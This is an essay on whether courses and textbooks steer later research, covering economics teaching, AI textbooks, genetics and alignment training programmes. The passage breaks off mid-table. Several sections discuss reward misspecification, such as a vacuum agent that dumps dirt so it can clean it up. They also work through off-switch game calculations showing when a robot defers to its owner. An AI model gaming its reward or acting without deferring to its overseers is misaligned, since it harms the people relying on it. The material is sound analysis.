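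The difference is easiest to see with unemployment. In the simplest supply-and-demand model, wages fall until everyone who wants a job at the going wage has one. In the kind of model that CORE uses, an employer can't write into a contract exactly how hard someone must work, so the employer pays more than the worker would accept, to give the worker a reason to keep the job. When all employers do this, some people can't find work even though they would take it at the going wage. Students in the standard course might learn this late, as an imperfection in the labour market. *The Economy* covers strategic behaviour and incomplete contracts in much of its first seven chapters, then introduces the competitive market in chapter 8 as a special case.

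Mankiw's essay contains an objection to this sort of course, though it does not discuss CORE by name. He compares instructors to ambassadors, who should represent the views of most economists and not their own. He is wary of "niche" textbooks that rebuild the whole subject around a topic such as unequal information, even when he considers the topic important. Bowles and Carlin also claim to represent the profession, but they look at the tools economists use in their research, whereas Mankiw looks at the conclusions they agree on. These can differ, since nearly all economists may agree that rent control is inefficient while hardly any write papers about it. A beginner who will take only one course arguably needs the agreed conclusions more, but someone who wants to understand what economists now do would be better off with CORE.

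Other critics think CORE changes too little. Komlos (2020), in *Time for a change*, welcomes it but wants further additions. *Core and periphery in the reform of Econ 101* praises CORE's content but objects that it keeps the usual teaching method, in which lecturers explain models and students show that they understand them. It argues that students also need practice judging which model fits a situation and what the model hides, and that projects and case studies would give them more of it.

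CORE has had some success with lecturers. A version for students outside economics was tested at British universities including Bristol, Exeter and Manchester, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Economy, Society, and Public Policy*. Prospect's *How a new economics syllabus is preparing students for the real-world economy* (2018) presented the course as an alternative that undergraduates worldwide were already using.

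Adoption doesn't show how much students learn. Bowles and Carlin say that first-year students can learn the new material, and the spread of the course makes that believable. But they compared only the contents of textbooks. To find out whether CORE students understand the economy better than students who use Mankiw's textbook, someone would have to teach the two courses to similar groups and give both groups the same test, preferably one that neither textbook's authors had written.

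It is also too early to expect much effect on research. The printed edition of *The Economy* came out in 2017. A student who used it that autumn, took a three-year degree and then spent six years on a doctorate would finish in 2026. Even if such students later work on different topics, it will be hard to attribute the change to CORE, because the course teaches what researchers were already doing.

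### Students ask for rival schools

Student campaigners want a different reform. In an open letter in June 2000, economics students in France complained of "imaginary worlds" and uncontrolled use of mathematics, and asked to be taught several approaches to the subject. After the financial crisis of 2008, students at the University of Manchester founded the Post-Crash Economics Society because their courses covered so little of the crash. In 2014, student groups from many countries issued a joint appeal for pluralism. They wanted courses to include neglected schools such as Marxist, feminist, ecological and Austrian economics, a wider range of research methods, and more contact with other social sciences.

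A course of this kind might teach three separate explanations of unemployment. A neoclassical economist might blame wages that are too high, a Keynesian might blame weak demand, and a Marxist might argue that employers benefit from a reserve of people without work. Bowles and Carlin call this "pluralism by juxtaposition" and prefer "pluralism by integration", which combines insights from different schools in one model. *Differing perspectives on introductory economics textbooks* (2020) quotes their reason, that integration helps students "to do economics rather than simply to talk about it". The risk is that whoever builds the model decides which insights to include. CORE can easily accommodate a Marxist's point about the power of employers, but it would have more trouble with an economist's doubt that such models explain much.

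Mankiw would limit both reforms. He argues that an economist with minority views should either teach the mainstream in the first course or leave that course to others, and can teach the minority view in an advanced elective. This is fair to students who want to know what most economists think. But if every department followed this rule, most students would never hear a minority view from someone who held it, and the minority would find it harder to recruit.

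Critics on both the left and the right have demanded that students hear rival views. In the late 1940s, Beadle and his allies, who wanted students taught less Keynes, asked MIT to assign readings that disagreed with Samuelson. Samuelson's publisher agreed to produce a companion volume of such readings. By the late 1960s, radical economists were attacking the same textbook for being right-wing.

Campaigners sometimes make strong claims about the effects of the standard course. The description of *Econ 101 is failing college students (with Abigail Acheson and Nouhaila Oudija)*, an episode of the podcast Pitchfork Economics, blames the course for disastrous effects on the economy. It also cites a survey by the student network Rethinking Economics in which most college students were critical of the American economic system. If the course is meant to make students admire that system, it seems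 not to be very effective, but a survey of opinions can't show what the students would have thought without the course, or whether a pluralist course would have taught them more.

Some lecturers have found ways to combine textbooks without waiting for a general reform. *Teaching ECON 101* proposes pairing Mankiw's textbook with one by Komlos, for instructors who don't want to redesign everything. The University of Waikato in New Zealand uses CORE in one first-year course and Mankiw in another, after more than a decade of teaching from Mankiw alone. The lecturer who describes this in *Differing perspectives on introductory economics textbooks* believes students who take both are better prepared for further study. But students have to take two courses to get both views, and many only ever take one.

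## What did artificial intelligence textbooks take for granted?

The introductory economics course lagged behind changes in economists' research, but artificial intelligence (AI) textbooks shared two assumptions with mainstream research for decades. The first was that intelligence consists of manipulating symbols according to rules, so students heard little about neural networks, which today's leading systems use. The second was that a person gives the machine the correct objective before the AI researcher's work begins.

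A symbolic program stores statements such as "block A is on block B" and applies rules to them. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. A training procedure changes the weights when the network gives a wrong answer, so nobody has to write rules for it. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built a network called the perceptron with money from the US Office of Naval Research, and people began to argue publicly about what such machines could eventually do.

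### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The best-known example from the debate is exclusive-or, which should give "on" when exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose a single output unit multiplies the two inputs by weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, adds the results, and switches on if the total exceeds a threshold $t$. To compute exclusive-or it would need

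$$w_1 > t, \qquad w_2 > t, \qquad 0 \le t, \qquad w_1 + w_2 \le t.$$

The first two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2t$. Since $t$ is not negative, $2t$ is at least $t$, so the sum must exceed $t$. This contradicts the last condition, so no choice of weights works.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. It switches on only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output's total. If each input has a weight of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, one active input gives a total of 1 and two give 0. Researchers knew by 1961 that extra layers could help, but they didn't know how to train them. When a single-layer network makes a mistake, the trainer can see which weights to change. With an extra layer, the trainer knows what the output should have been but not what the units in the middle should have done.

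Minsky and Papert's main results concern larger images. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) explains them in terms of how many image points each intermediate unit receives signals from. Rosenblatt's first machine had a grid of 400 light sensors, and each intermediate unit received signals from at most 40 of them. Minsky and Papert proved that to tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even, at least one unit must receive signals from the whole grid. To tell whether a figure is all in one piece on a grid of 100 by 100, units must each receive signals from many hundreds of points. This defeats the purpose of a machine that combines simple local observations, and an ordinary computer program can do both tasks easily.

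David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that people also can't see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots. The cover of Minsky and Papert's book showed two patterns, one connected and one not, and Block thought it virtually impossible to tell by eye which was which. His reply is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, which is what Rosenblatt wanted, but it wouldn't reassure someone who wanted a useful machine.

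Minsky and Papert had no comparable theorem about training networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and called testing it an important research problem. According to Olazaran, people nevertheless took the book as showing that neural networks in general were not worth pursuing. Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had appropriated the book to argue this, and said that more than half of it reported things perceptrons could do. But by then neural networks had become popular again, and Papert had reason to distance himself from the verdict. In 1981 Minsky had told a journalist, with no sign of regret, that the book had put a stop to papers on perceptrons.

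### How the argument ended

Two of the three main American groups had left neural network research before the book came out. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to antennas and telephone lines. At the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), money for neural networks was running out by the mid-1960s, and Charles Rosen recalled that his team "never solved the problem of training more than one layer of weights". The team hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI, and built a mobile robot called Shakey.

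Rosenblatt kept working but could not get money for a large project. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that his office could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could spend hundreds of thousands or even millions. ARPA favoured symbolic AI, and Rosenblatt was not promising practical applications. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

Olazaran argues that nothing in Minsky and Papert's results compelled anyone to abandon neural networks. In a later article, he attributes what he calls the official interpretation of the debate to the rise of symbolic AI, with its own authority structure and control over resources. His interviews support the part about money. But he also adopts a principle from the sociology of science that technical superiority can't explain how a controversy ends, because researchers settle what counts as superior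 through the controversy itself. That rules out in advance the SRI researchers' own explanation to him that they were stuck. Neural networks returned in the 1980s along with back-propagation, a method for working out how much each weight contributed to an error. It was reasonable to leave a method that had stalled, but not to tell students that someone had proved it hopeless.

Minsky thought the silence that followed had another cause, which was that he and Papert had spent a year too long on the book and proved all the easy results. "We didn't leave anything for students to do," he said. This fits Kuhn's view that newcomers learn a field by solving problems like those already solved. But it is also a flattering account for Minsky and Papert of why the field died, and it leaves out the problem of training networks with more layers, which was still open but probably too hard for a beginner.

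### How much space the textbooks gave to neural networks

Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* identifies seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. All eight of their authors had degrees from MIT or Stanford, three had earned doctorates under Minsky, and four worked at SRI. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, wrote the most widely adopted of these textbooks. Elaine Rich's 1983 textbook was its main rival in the 1980s. Wooldridge (2022), a computer scientist who had written a chapter for the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, checked how the AI textbooks on his own shelves treated neural networks. The table combines his findings with the Communications of the ACM's.

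| Book | Treatment of neural networks |
|---|---|
| Winston (1977) | None |
| *Handbook of Artificial Intelligence*, vol. 3 (1982) | Mentions perceptrons under pattern recognition |
| Rich (1983) | One paragraph, which says that attempts to train random networks had not met with "any degree of success" |
| Ginsberg (1993) | Clear explanation of simple networks, but no training methods |
| Russell and Norvig (1995) | Full chapter, including back-propagation, but judges networks unsuitable as a basis for AI "in their present form" |

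Winston's omission is striking because he specialised in machine learning and computer vision, two subjects that neural networks now dominate. Matt Ginsberg had a more practical objection in 1993. He thought neural networks would be in serious difficulty if they needed a trillion units. Wooldridge comments that the growth of computing power has surprised many people.

Far more students learned this version of AI than had ever worked on a perceptron. American universities awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1970–71 and 15,121 ten years later. In 1978 the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society, recommended an AI elective on knowledge representation, search and system architecture. It also recommended teaching LISP in a core course, so students learned symbolic AI's main tool before they chose a research topic.

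But the textbooks came too late to have caused the turn to symbolic AI. SRI's researchers had changed direction by 1966, five years before the first of the seven books appeared. Textbooks could only have prolonged the neglect, and they were not the only obstacle. Olazaran reports that symbolic AI researchers at a few centres, including MIT and Stanford, monopolised access to ARPA's computers around 1960. Even a student who rejected the views in Winston's book would have needed a supervisor and access to a computer.

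Neural network research survived where researchers depended less on AI departments. Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, David Willshaw in Britain, Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan and Stephen Grossberg in the United States all worked on neural networks in the 1970s. Much of this work belonged to psychology or the study of the brain. In Britain, a 1973 government-commissioned review of AI gave brain-oriented computing as much attention as symbolic AI. Cheap modems eventually used Widrow's training method to adapt to each telephone line, and he described the result as "a neural net with one neuron".

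This difference between places suggests that AI's training and institutions mattered, but the comparison is imperfect because someone who wants to model memory in the brain has a reason to study neural networks even when a symbolic program performs better. Later work continued under names such as machine learning and pattern recognition, so students could learn about neural networks without taking a course called AI. AI itself became "more pluralistic" after the market for expert systems (programs built from specialists' rules) collapsed around 1990, according to a later column in Communications of the ACM. By 1995 the new leading textbook explained how to train multilayer networks, well over a decade before they came to dominate the field. Wooldridge thinks the earlier doubts may have been reasonable, and he is probably right about most of them, given the computers of the time. Rich's two-sentence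 dismissal is harder to defend, because students could not tell from it whether the obstacle was permanent.

### An objective from outside

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig organised their 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, around agents, systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them. This framework could include both symbols and neural networks, but it introduced the other assumption. The book's second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an ideal rational agent as one that does whatever it expects will maximise its performance measure, given what it has perceived and its built-in knowledge. The performance measure is a standard of success "imposed by some authority", meaning an outside observer.

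Russell and Norvig knew that whoever sets the performance measure could get it wrong. In one example, a vacuum-cleaning agent scores points for the amount of dirt it cleans up. They warn in a footnote that a clever agent would bring in a load of dirt each morning and clean that up, since "you often get what you ask for". Their remedy is for a person to write a measure of how clean the floor is instead, although they admit this is harder. They do not consider an agent that could notice the measure might be wrong. Their basic agent program doesn't contain the performance measure, because someone applies it from outside to judge the result.

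Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto did much the same in their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program receives a number called the reward at each step and learns to maximise the total. They advise rewarding a chess program only for winning, because a program that also gets points for taking pieces might learn to take them and lose the game. One exercise describes a robot that gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times. The robot never gets any faster, because escaping after 10 steps and after 10,000 steps both give a total of 1. A penalty of 1 for every step instead would fix this, because the totals would then be −10 and −10,000. The exercise is a good lesson in how rewards go wrong, but the student solves it by finding the right reward, and the robot maximises whatever reward it is given.

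Sutton and Barto also state a "reward hypothesis", that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions a goal must meet for this to be true. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis as one of the dogmas that have shaped the field. Even if a reward can express every goal, people may still write down the wrong reward. The maze robot's designer, for example, had a goal that was easy to express as a reward, but chose a reward that didn't express it.

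### A robot that can ask first

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Russell and three colleagues at Berkeley proposed a different kind of agent, a robot that tries to do what a person wants without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether it should go ahead. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a version in which the value of the action is first drawn at random. The person knows this value, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it.

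Suppose a household robot finds a box of old papers while clearing an attic. If the papers are rubbish, throwing them away is worth 10 to the owner. If they are family letters, it is worth −15. In 70 per cent of such cases the papers are rubbish. Asking costs 1, because it interrupts the owner, who always gives the right answer. A robot with the fixed objective "clear the attic" counts every box as worth 10. A robot that is uncertain, and has the right probabilities, calculates

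$$\text{act: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times (-15) = 2.5, \qquad \text{ask: } 0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 - 1 = 6.$$

| Choice | Value as the certain robot calculates it | Value as the uncertain robot calculates it |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the box away | 10 | 2.5 |
| Ask first | 9 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

The certain robot throws the box away, because asking would only lose points. Over 100 boxes it earns the owner 250 points and destroys 30 boxes of letters. The uncertain robot asks each time, without needing a separate rule about obeying people. It earns 600 points and destroys no letters.

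Asking is worthwhile even if the owner is sometimes wrong. If the owner gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, asking is still worth 4.85. It stops being worthwhile only when the owner is wrong about 30 per cent of the time. *The Off-Switch Game* similarly assumes a person who is "somewhat rational".

The robot's probabilities matter more. If it is 95 per cent sure that a box is rubbish, acting is worth 8.75 and asking 8.5, so it throws the box away without asking. That is sensible if 95 per cent is correct, but if the true figure is still 70 per cent, this robot does as much damage as the one with the fixed objective. Uncertainty protects the owner only while the robot has enough of it, and a robot that learns from past answers gradually becomes more certain. The calculation also assumes that engineers can build a robot that chooses by these numbers. This is easier to imagine for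 a program with a written objective than for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training.

### What Russell changed in the textbook

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the old assumption the "standard model" and says in the first chapter that it is probably not the right model in the long run. The model works for chess, where the rules define winning. But a self-driving car with safety as its only goal would never leave the garage, and it is hard to say in advance how much risk, delay or discomfort a passenger should accept. The book calls the task of making a machine's objectives agree with people's real preferences the value alignment problem, which many newcomers now learn about in alignment courses rather than from AI textbooks. It recommends machines that pursue people's objectives while remaining uncertain what those objectives are, which gives the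 machines a reason to ask permission and accept human control.

The contents list of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* also includes a section called "Risks and Benefits of AI" in the opening chapter. The list published by the bookseller Eyrolles shows another section, "Unknown Preferences", directly after one on the value of information. It fits there because learning about preferences is a way of gathering information. Russell and Norvig had told students in 1995 that gathering useful information is an important part of rationality, and that an agent should look before crossing a road. The robot in the attic also gathers information before acting when it asks about the box. The 1995 book therefore already contained most of the mathematics, but the agents it defined used it to learn about the world and not about their own objective.

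The revision could reach many students. Covington (2025), in *Where did the rest of AI go?*, repeats a report that 1,500 colleges use the textbook. But later chapters still teach standard methods for problems where someone has already specified the rewards. If students learn mainly from the problems they solve, as Kuhn thought, a warning in chapter 1 may have little effect on those who then spend a term maximising given rewards. Statistics textbooks that explained power but left it out of their examples had the same weakness.

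### Did the textbooks create the blind spot?

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), raised the problem in 1960. He warned that if people build a machine they cannot easily interrupt, they had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. Russell and Norvig's footnote about the dirt shows that the idea was also familiar in 1995. The textbooks left the problem to whoever wrote the performance measure, but no chapter taught that person how to write one.

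The assumption is also much older than any AI textbook and common outside AI. As the fourth edition points out, control engineers minimise a given cost, statisticians minimise a given loss, and economists describe people who maximise a given utility. People in these fields learned from different books and made the same assumption, which is strong evidence that Russell and Norvig recorded it rather than created it. It was also convenient, because a researcher who accepts a fixed objective can prove that a method is optimal and compare it fairly with others, and the programs of the time were usually too weak for a badly chosen objective to do much harm.

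The textbooks may still have helped the assumption last. Abel and his colleagues say that the three dogmas shape much of what researchers think of as the science of reinforcement learning, but this is the judgement of people inside the field, and they don't separate the effect of teaching from that of the methods' success. Programs trained with fixed rewards had beaten champions at Go, so researchers had good reasons to keep using them. *Reward is enough* (2021), which Sutton co-wrote, suggests that agents that learn to maximise reward could develop most of the abilities that make up intelligence, and perhaps general intelligence. Someone could accept this and still agree with Russell that people will often choose the wrong reward.

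Russell taught the standard model for two decades and then rejected it, which is evidence against a strong effect of textbooks on experts but weaker evidence about students. To test whether the textbook affects students, someone could give the same design task, such as the robot in the attic, to graduates of courses that used the third edition and graduates of courses that used the fourth, and count how many in each group let the robot ask.

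## Is there causal evidence that courses change later work?

The students on Delbrück's phage course had applied to spend a summer counting viruses, so many of them might have worked on phages anyway. None of the historical cases shows what people would have done without the course. The usual solution is to decide at random who takes the course, or to find a situation in which chance had a similar effect. Researchers have tried this, with varying success, on judges, school pupils and university students. Most of their studies measure what people believed when the course ended. One measures decisions that people made at work for years afterwards, but none measures what anyone chose to research.

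### Judges who studied economics

In 1976 Henry Manne, a leader of the movement to apply economics to law, started an economics course for US federal judges. It lasted two or three weeks and was held at beach hotels. Manne's centre paid the judges' expenses, largely with money from corporations and pro-business foundations. The lecturers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson, whose lectures were usually about personal investment. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended.

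Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, estimated how the course affected the judges' rulings by comparing judges who attended at different times. Judges who never attended were a poor comparison, because their rulings were already different and were changing in different ways. Suppose one judge attended in 1980 and a colleague on the same court attended in 1984. If the first judge's rulings changed between 1979 and 1982 and the colleague's did not, the course is a plausible explanation. When a judge attended depended partly on chance, because the course had more applicants than places from 1977 until the late 1980s and accepted whoever applied first. Courts also assign most cases at random, so colleagues should have faced similar cases.

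In the six years after attending the course, appeal judges voted against federal labour and environmental agencies about 16 percentage points more often than they otherwise would have. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 29 points. The language of their opinions also became more like that of economics, by about a third of a standard deviation. Trial judges became 6 percentage points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison, although the course did not emphasise criminal law.

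The judges seem to have learned concepts more than techniques. Ruth Bader Ginsburg thanked Manne for "lifting the veil on such mysteries as regression analyses", but judges did not use more statistical language after the course. A way of reasoning can evidently influence even people who reject the teacher's opinions. Robert Carter, who called himself a social progressive, thought the economists had "Neanderthal views on race and social policy", but he said the course had led him to measure the cost of a social good against the gain.

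There are three reasons for caution. Judges may have started to vote against the agencies more often in the three years before they attended, in which case some may have signed up because their views were already changing. This trend disappears when Ash et al. control for how many of a judge's colleagues had attended, but they can't rule the trend out. The effect on votes disappears when the analysis gives more weight to courts and years with more cases. The judges also got more than lectures, because Manne's centre kept sending them material and inviting them to events.

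Ash and colleagues also calculate that the course could account for 10 per cent of the rise in judicial conservatism between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, which goes further than their evidence supports. They multiply an effect of 5 percentage points by the 40 per cent of judges who attended, which gives 2 of the 20 points by which conservative voting rose. But the 5-point effect has a standard error of 7 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

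Cao also analysed the text of judges' opinions and found that law school predicts how much economic language judges use, but later judicial training does not. This may be compatible with Ash and colleagues' results, because the effect they found on language also disappears when they include all years rather than only those close to the course. The effect they found on votes against the agencies lasts. Cao's finding fits the idea that people's first training matters most, but people choose their law schools, so it could also reflect existing differences between the students at each school.

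A short course can probably change how experienced professionals make decisions. This is harder to apply to research, because judges have to rule on the cases they are assigned, while researchers choose their questions. Random assignment makes the study more credible, but it also kept the judges from showing a new interest by choosing different cases.

### Starting genetics without Mendel

Genetics courses usually start with Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas, in which a single gene determines whether a pea is yellow or green. The English biologist W. F. R. Weldon objected in 1902 that real peas come in every shade between the two. He thought that the effect of an inherited factor depends on its context, and that Mendel's neat patterns appeared only because Mendel had bred most of the variation out of his plants. Weldon died in 1906 with his book on inheritance unfinished.

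In *Genetic Determinism in the Genetics Curriculum*, Jamieson and Radick (2017) asked what students would believe today if Weldon had won the argument. They wanted to know whether a course based on his ideas would weaken students' belief in genetic determinism, the view that genes fix people's characteristics more or less regardless of their environment. This is a small version of Fleck's question about whether medicine could have developed differently, although a course can only test the effect on students' beliefs, not on the science itself.

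In 2013, 28 second-year humanities students at the University of Leeds volunteered for nine lectures that emphasised environment and development. The first lecture showed them a diagram of the many causes of heart disease and asked what "the gene for" it might be. The comparison group was 28 first-year biology students who took the university's standard course of 33 lectures, which began with Mendel. Both groups answered the same questionnaire before and after, with a lower score meaning less belief in the power of genes. The humanities students went from −3.9 to −6.8, while the biology students barely changed, from −4.5 to −4.3. The share of humanities students who agreed that Jamaican sprinters owe their success to selection during slavery fell from 54 to 36 per cent.

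This is weak evidence that the order of topics matters. As Jamieson and Radick acknowledge, the groups had different backgrounds, different lecturers and courses of very different lengths. Nobody assigned the students at random or checked whether the change lasted, and the questionnaire was not very reliable. The last lecture discussed the problems of genetic determinism, so the humanities students may just have learned which answers their lecturer preferred. The trial does show that students can cope with a course that starts with complicated cases. All 28 finished it and passed a test, though each received £100 for completing the course.

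*Humane genomics education can reduce racism* (Donovan, Weindling and colleagues, 2024) reports a much stronger experiment with 15 teachers and 1,063 pupils in six US states. The researchers studied genetic essentialism, the belief that each race has a genetic essence that determines its members' traits. Each teacher taught two three-week units, one on basic genetics and one on human genetic variation and how genes and environments interact. The researchers randomly chose which unit each class got first. They also kept the term "genetic essentialism" out of the lessons and checked that pupils were not hiding views they thought unacceptable.

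After three weeks, the classes that had started with human variation believed less in genetic essentialism than those that had started with basic genetics. The effect was modest. About one in 14 pupils would give up the belief after taking the unit (confidence interval one in 8 to one in 131), or about two in a class of 30. The teachers had also received 40 hours of training, so the same material might have a smaller effect in an ordinary school.

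In a second experiment, Donovan and colleagues gave one-hour online lessons to 1,001 undergraduates and found similar effects on beliefs. Learning how little genetic variation lies between races seemed to have the most effect. Jamieson and Radick had suspected that starting with Mendel was the problem, but BSCS Science Learning, the organisation where Donovan works, says its data suggest that the unit works best after pupils have learned the basics. For beliefs about race, including the complicated material seems to matter more than teaching it first. Order could matter more for belief in the power of genes generally. The University of Leeds' *Call for participants in genetics teaching study* invited instructors around the world to join a larger experiment on that question in spring 2024.

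Students can also know something without using it. *Addressing the Challenges of Multifactorial Genetics Instruction* reports that pre-medical students answering practice questions for the medical school entrance exam were more likely to consider the environment when the question explicitly asked about it. Researchers choosing a project rarely get such a reminder, so a change in belief measured by a questionnaire may not change their work.

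### Three lecturers on the same electron

Kaiser's history of quantum teaching covers what lecturers taught much more than what their students concluded. Baily and Finkelstein (2014), in *Teaching Quantum Interpretations*, compared what was taught with what students concluded in courses for engineering students at the University of Colorado. They asked students about the double-slit experiment with single electrons. One lecturer had taught that each electron goes through one slit or the other, and another that each electron is a spread-out wave that passes through both. A third had concentrated on calculating the wave pattern that many electrons build up on a detector.

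At the end of the term, most of the second lecturer's students said that each electron goes through both slits, while the first lecturer's students were the least likely to say so. The third lecturer's students split about evenly between those two views and the view that physicists should only predict measurements. These results come from 64, 133 and 46 students respectively. The students were not randomly assigned to lecturers, but their answers were close to what their own lecturer had taught.

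The students gave quite different answers about electrons in atoms. In all three courses, the most common view was that an electron, like an everyday object, has a definite position even when nobody is observing it. The second lecturer wanted students to reject this view but had said little about interpretation when teaching atoms, and about three-quarters of the class did not reject it. The students had not applied what they learned about one experiment to another. So when a course leaves out a question, students may keep the answer they arrived with and not notice that they have one.

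Baily and Finkelstein then designed a course that discussed interpretation throughout, and taught it themselves. The share of students who found quantum mechanics interesting rose from 85 to 98 per cent the first time the course ran and from 86 to 93 per cent the second. In the first lecturer's course, that share fell from 84 to 65 per cent, although only 49 of the 94 enrolled students answered both surveys. Interest could affect research by influencing who stays in a field, but nobody tracked what these students did next, and few were likely to go into quantum physics because they were engineers. The new course also had two enthusiastic teachers who hoped it would work, which may have raised students' interest as much as the discussions of interpretation did.

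### What alumni of alignment programmes report

The evidence on alignment training is weaker than the evidence from any of these studies, because it comes mainly from asking people what they did afterwards. MATS, a research programme that pairs people entering AI safety with mentors, surveyed the alumni of its first four rounds in 2024. Of those who answered, 78 per cent were working on alignment or AI control, in a job, in an internship or independently.

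Only 72 people answered, 46 per cent of the alumni, so there were about 157 alumni in all. The true share working on alignment would be 36 per cent if none of the others did, and 90 per cent if all of them did. It is probably between 36 and 78 per cent, since people who have left a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

A complete survey would still not show what MATS had changed, because its participants had already chosen to apply to do alignment research. MATS tried to address this by asking alumni what would have happened without the programme. Among those asked about their publications, 78 per cent said that the work "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened. But "possibly" is a very weak claim, and people are not good at guessing what they would have done otherwise. Their answers may also reflect gratitude to a programme that paid them and introduced them to their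 colleagues.

The answers are more useful as hints about how such a programme works. Of the alumni, 82 per cent said their peers were the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 72 per cent said the same of mentorship. This fits the idea that training influences research through access to people as well as what it teaches. One alumnus wrote that without MATS "I likely wouldn't have gone into technical research", and was unsure whether the change was for the better. The published results don't include the number of alumni who changed their research topic, which is the figure most relevant to concerns about narrowing.

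Introductory courses are harder still to evaluate, because they come earlier and take up less of a person's time. One of the founders of BlueDot Impact, which runs the best-known alignment course, has conceded that people take it because they are already interested, so nobody will ever know which steps they took because of it. This is too pessimistic, because BlueDot has had to turn away many applicants and could compare what they did later with what the people it admitted did.

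### A lottery for borderline applicants

In March 2025, BlueDot's alignment course was admitting about 28 per cent of applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 280 places. The reviewers admit the 200 they are sure about and reject 640, which leaves 160 borderline applicants for the last 80 places. BlueDot could choose 80 of them at random. This would be nearly as fair as the normal process, since BlueDot staff have acknowledged that they sometimes miss promising people who write poor applications. Two years later, researchers would find out what all 160 were working on, and someone who did not know who had been admitted would sort the work by topic.

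Suppose that 30 per cent of the people who lose the lottery end up working on mechanistic interpretability, and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 40 per cent among the winners. With a 5 per cent significance threshold and 80 per cent power, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6)}{(0.4 - 0.3)^2} \approx 353.$$

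The study would therefore need about 710 borderline applicants, or five rounds of 160. A single round would probably be too small to detect a shift of this size, and its organisers might wrongly conclude that the course has no effect, much as psychologists did with their small experiments.

In practice, the number would be higher, because some people will not reply after two years and some winners will drop out. Some losers will also take the course later, since BlueDot sometimes accepts people on their third or fourth application. The table shows how much these problems could matter.

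| Assumption | Losers on the topic | Winners on the topic | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone replies and sticks to the lottery result | 30% | 40% | 710 |
| Only 70% reply | 30% | 40% | 1,010 |
| Only 70% reply, 20% of losers take the course later and 10% of winners drop out | 32% | 39% | 2,080 |
| Everyone replies, but only 20% of applicants enter alignment research | 6% | 8% | 5,100 |

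The last row is the most discouraging. Comparing only the people who entered alignment research would undo the benefit of the lottery. If the course bored people who were interested in agent foundations and they left the field, interpretability's share among the remaining winners would rise even though nobody had changed their mind. The researchers could still report that comparison, but they would have to count the people who left to interpret it.

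A lottery for admission also can't show whether a different syllabus would have led people to different topics, because it only compares taking the course with not taking it. BlueDot could test this by randomly assigning admitted students to two versions of the course, perhaps one with an extra week on interpretability and the other with an extra week on agent foundations. If students finish with a project of their own choice, BlueDot could compare project topics within months. All 280 students in each round would be included, so three rounds would be enough to detect a shift from 30 to 40 per cent in the share choosing a given topic, provided nearly everyone finished a project. The projects may not predict what students work on later in their careers, but they are much closer to research than a questionnaire is.

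The admission lottery would also be limited to measuring the effect on borderline applicants. The strongest applicants may do much of the field's later research, and they may be harder to influence, or easier if they take the readings more seriously. Neither experiment would detect an effect that reached everyone. If employers and funders came to see the problem as the course presents it, people who lost the lottery would have the same reasons to work on interpretability as those who won. If 40 per cent of each group did so, the study would find no effect, even though the course had changed the whole field.

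## When does fast agreement hurt a field?

A lottery for course places could show that a course moved people towards a topic, but not whether this helped or hurt the field. That would require comparing how the same field developed with early and with late agreement, which is impossible. Researchers have instead built simple mathematical models of groups trying to discover something. These models show what has to be true for early agreement to do harm, but they can't show what happened in any real field.

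### A textbook that learns from its readers

James March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, modelled an organisation that trains newcomers in its official beliefs, which he called its "code", and also improves the code by learning from its members. In a young field, the nearest thing to a code is the standard textbook or course.

The model has 30 yes-or-no questions about reality, each with a random correct answer of 1 or −1. Each of 50 people starts with a random belief on every question, either 1, −1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. The code starts at 0 on everything. In each period, people learn from the code and the code learns from people. Wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a person's, the person adopts it with probability $p_1$. The code pays attention only to people who are right about more questions than it is. If most of them disagree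 with it on a question, it changes to their answer with probability

$$1-(1-p_2)^k,$$

where $k$ is the number of them who disagree with the code minus the number who agree. This goes on until the code and all 50 people believe the same things. Nobody does an experiment or observes reality directly. Beliefs improve only because the code copies the best-informed people, mistakes included, and everyone else copies the code.

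A version with three people is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla study why people in cities sleep badly. They ask whether noise, light and working hours are each to blame, and the correct answer to all three questions is yes.

| | Noise | Light | Working hours | Correct answers |
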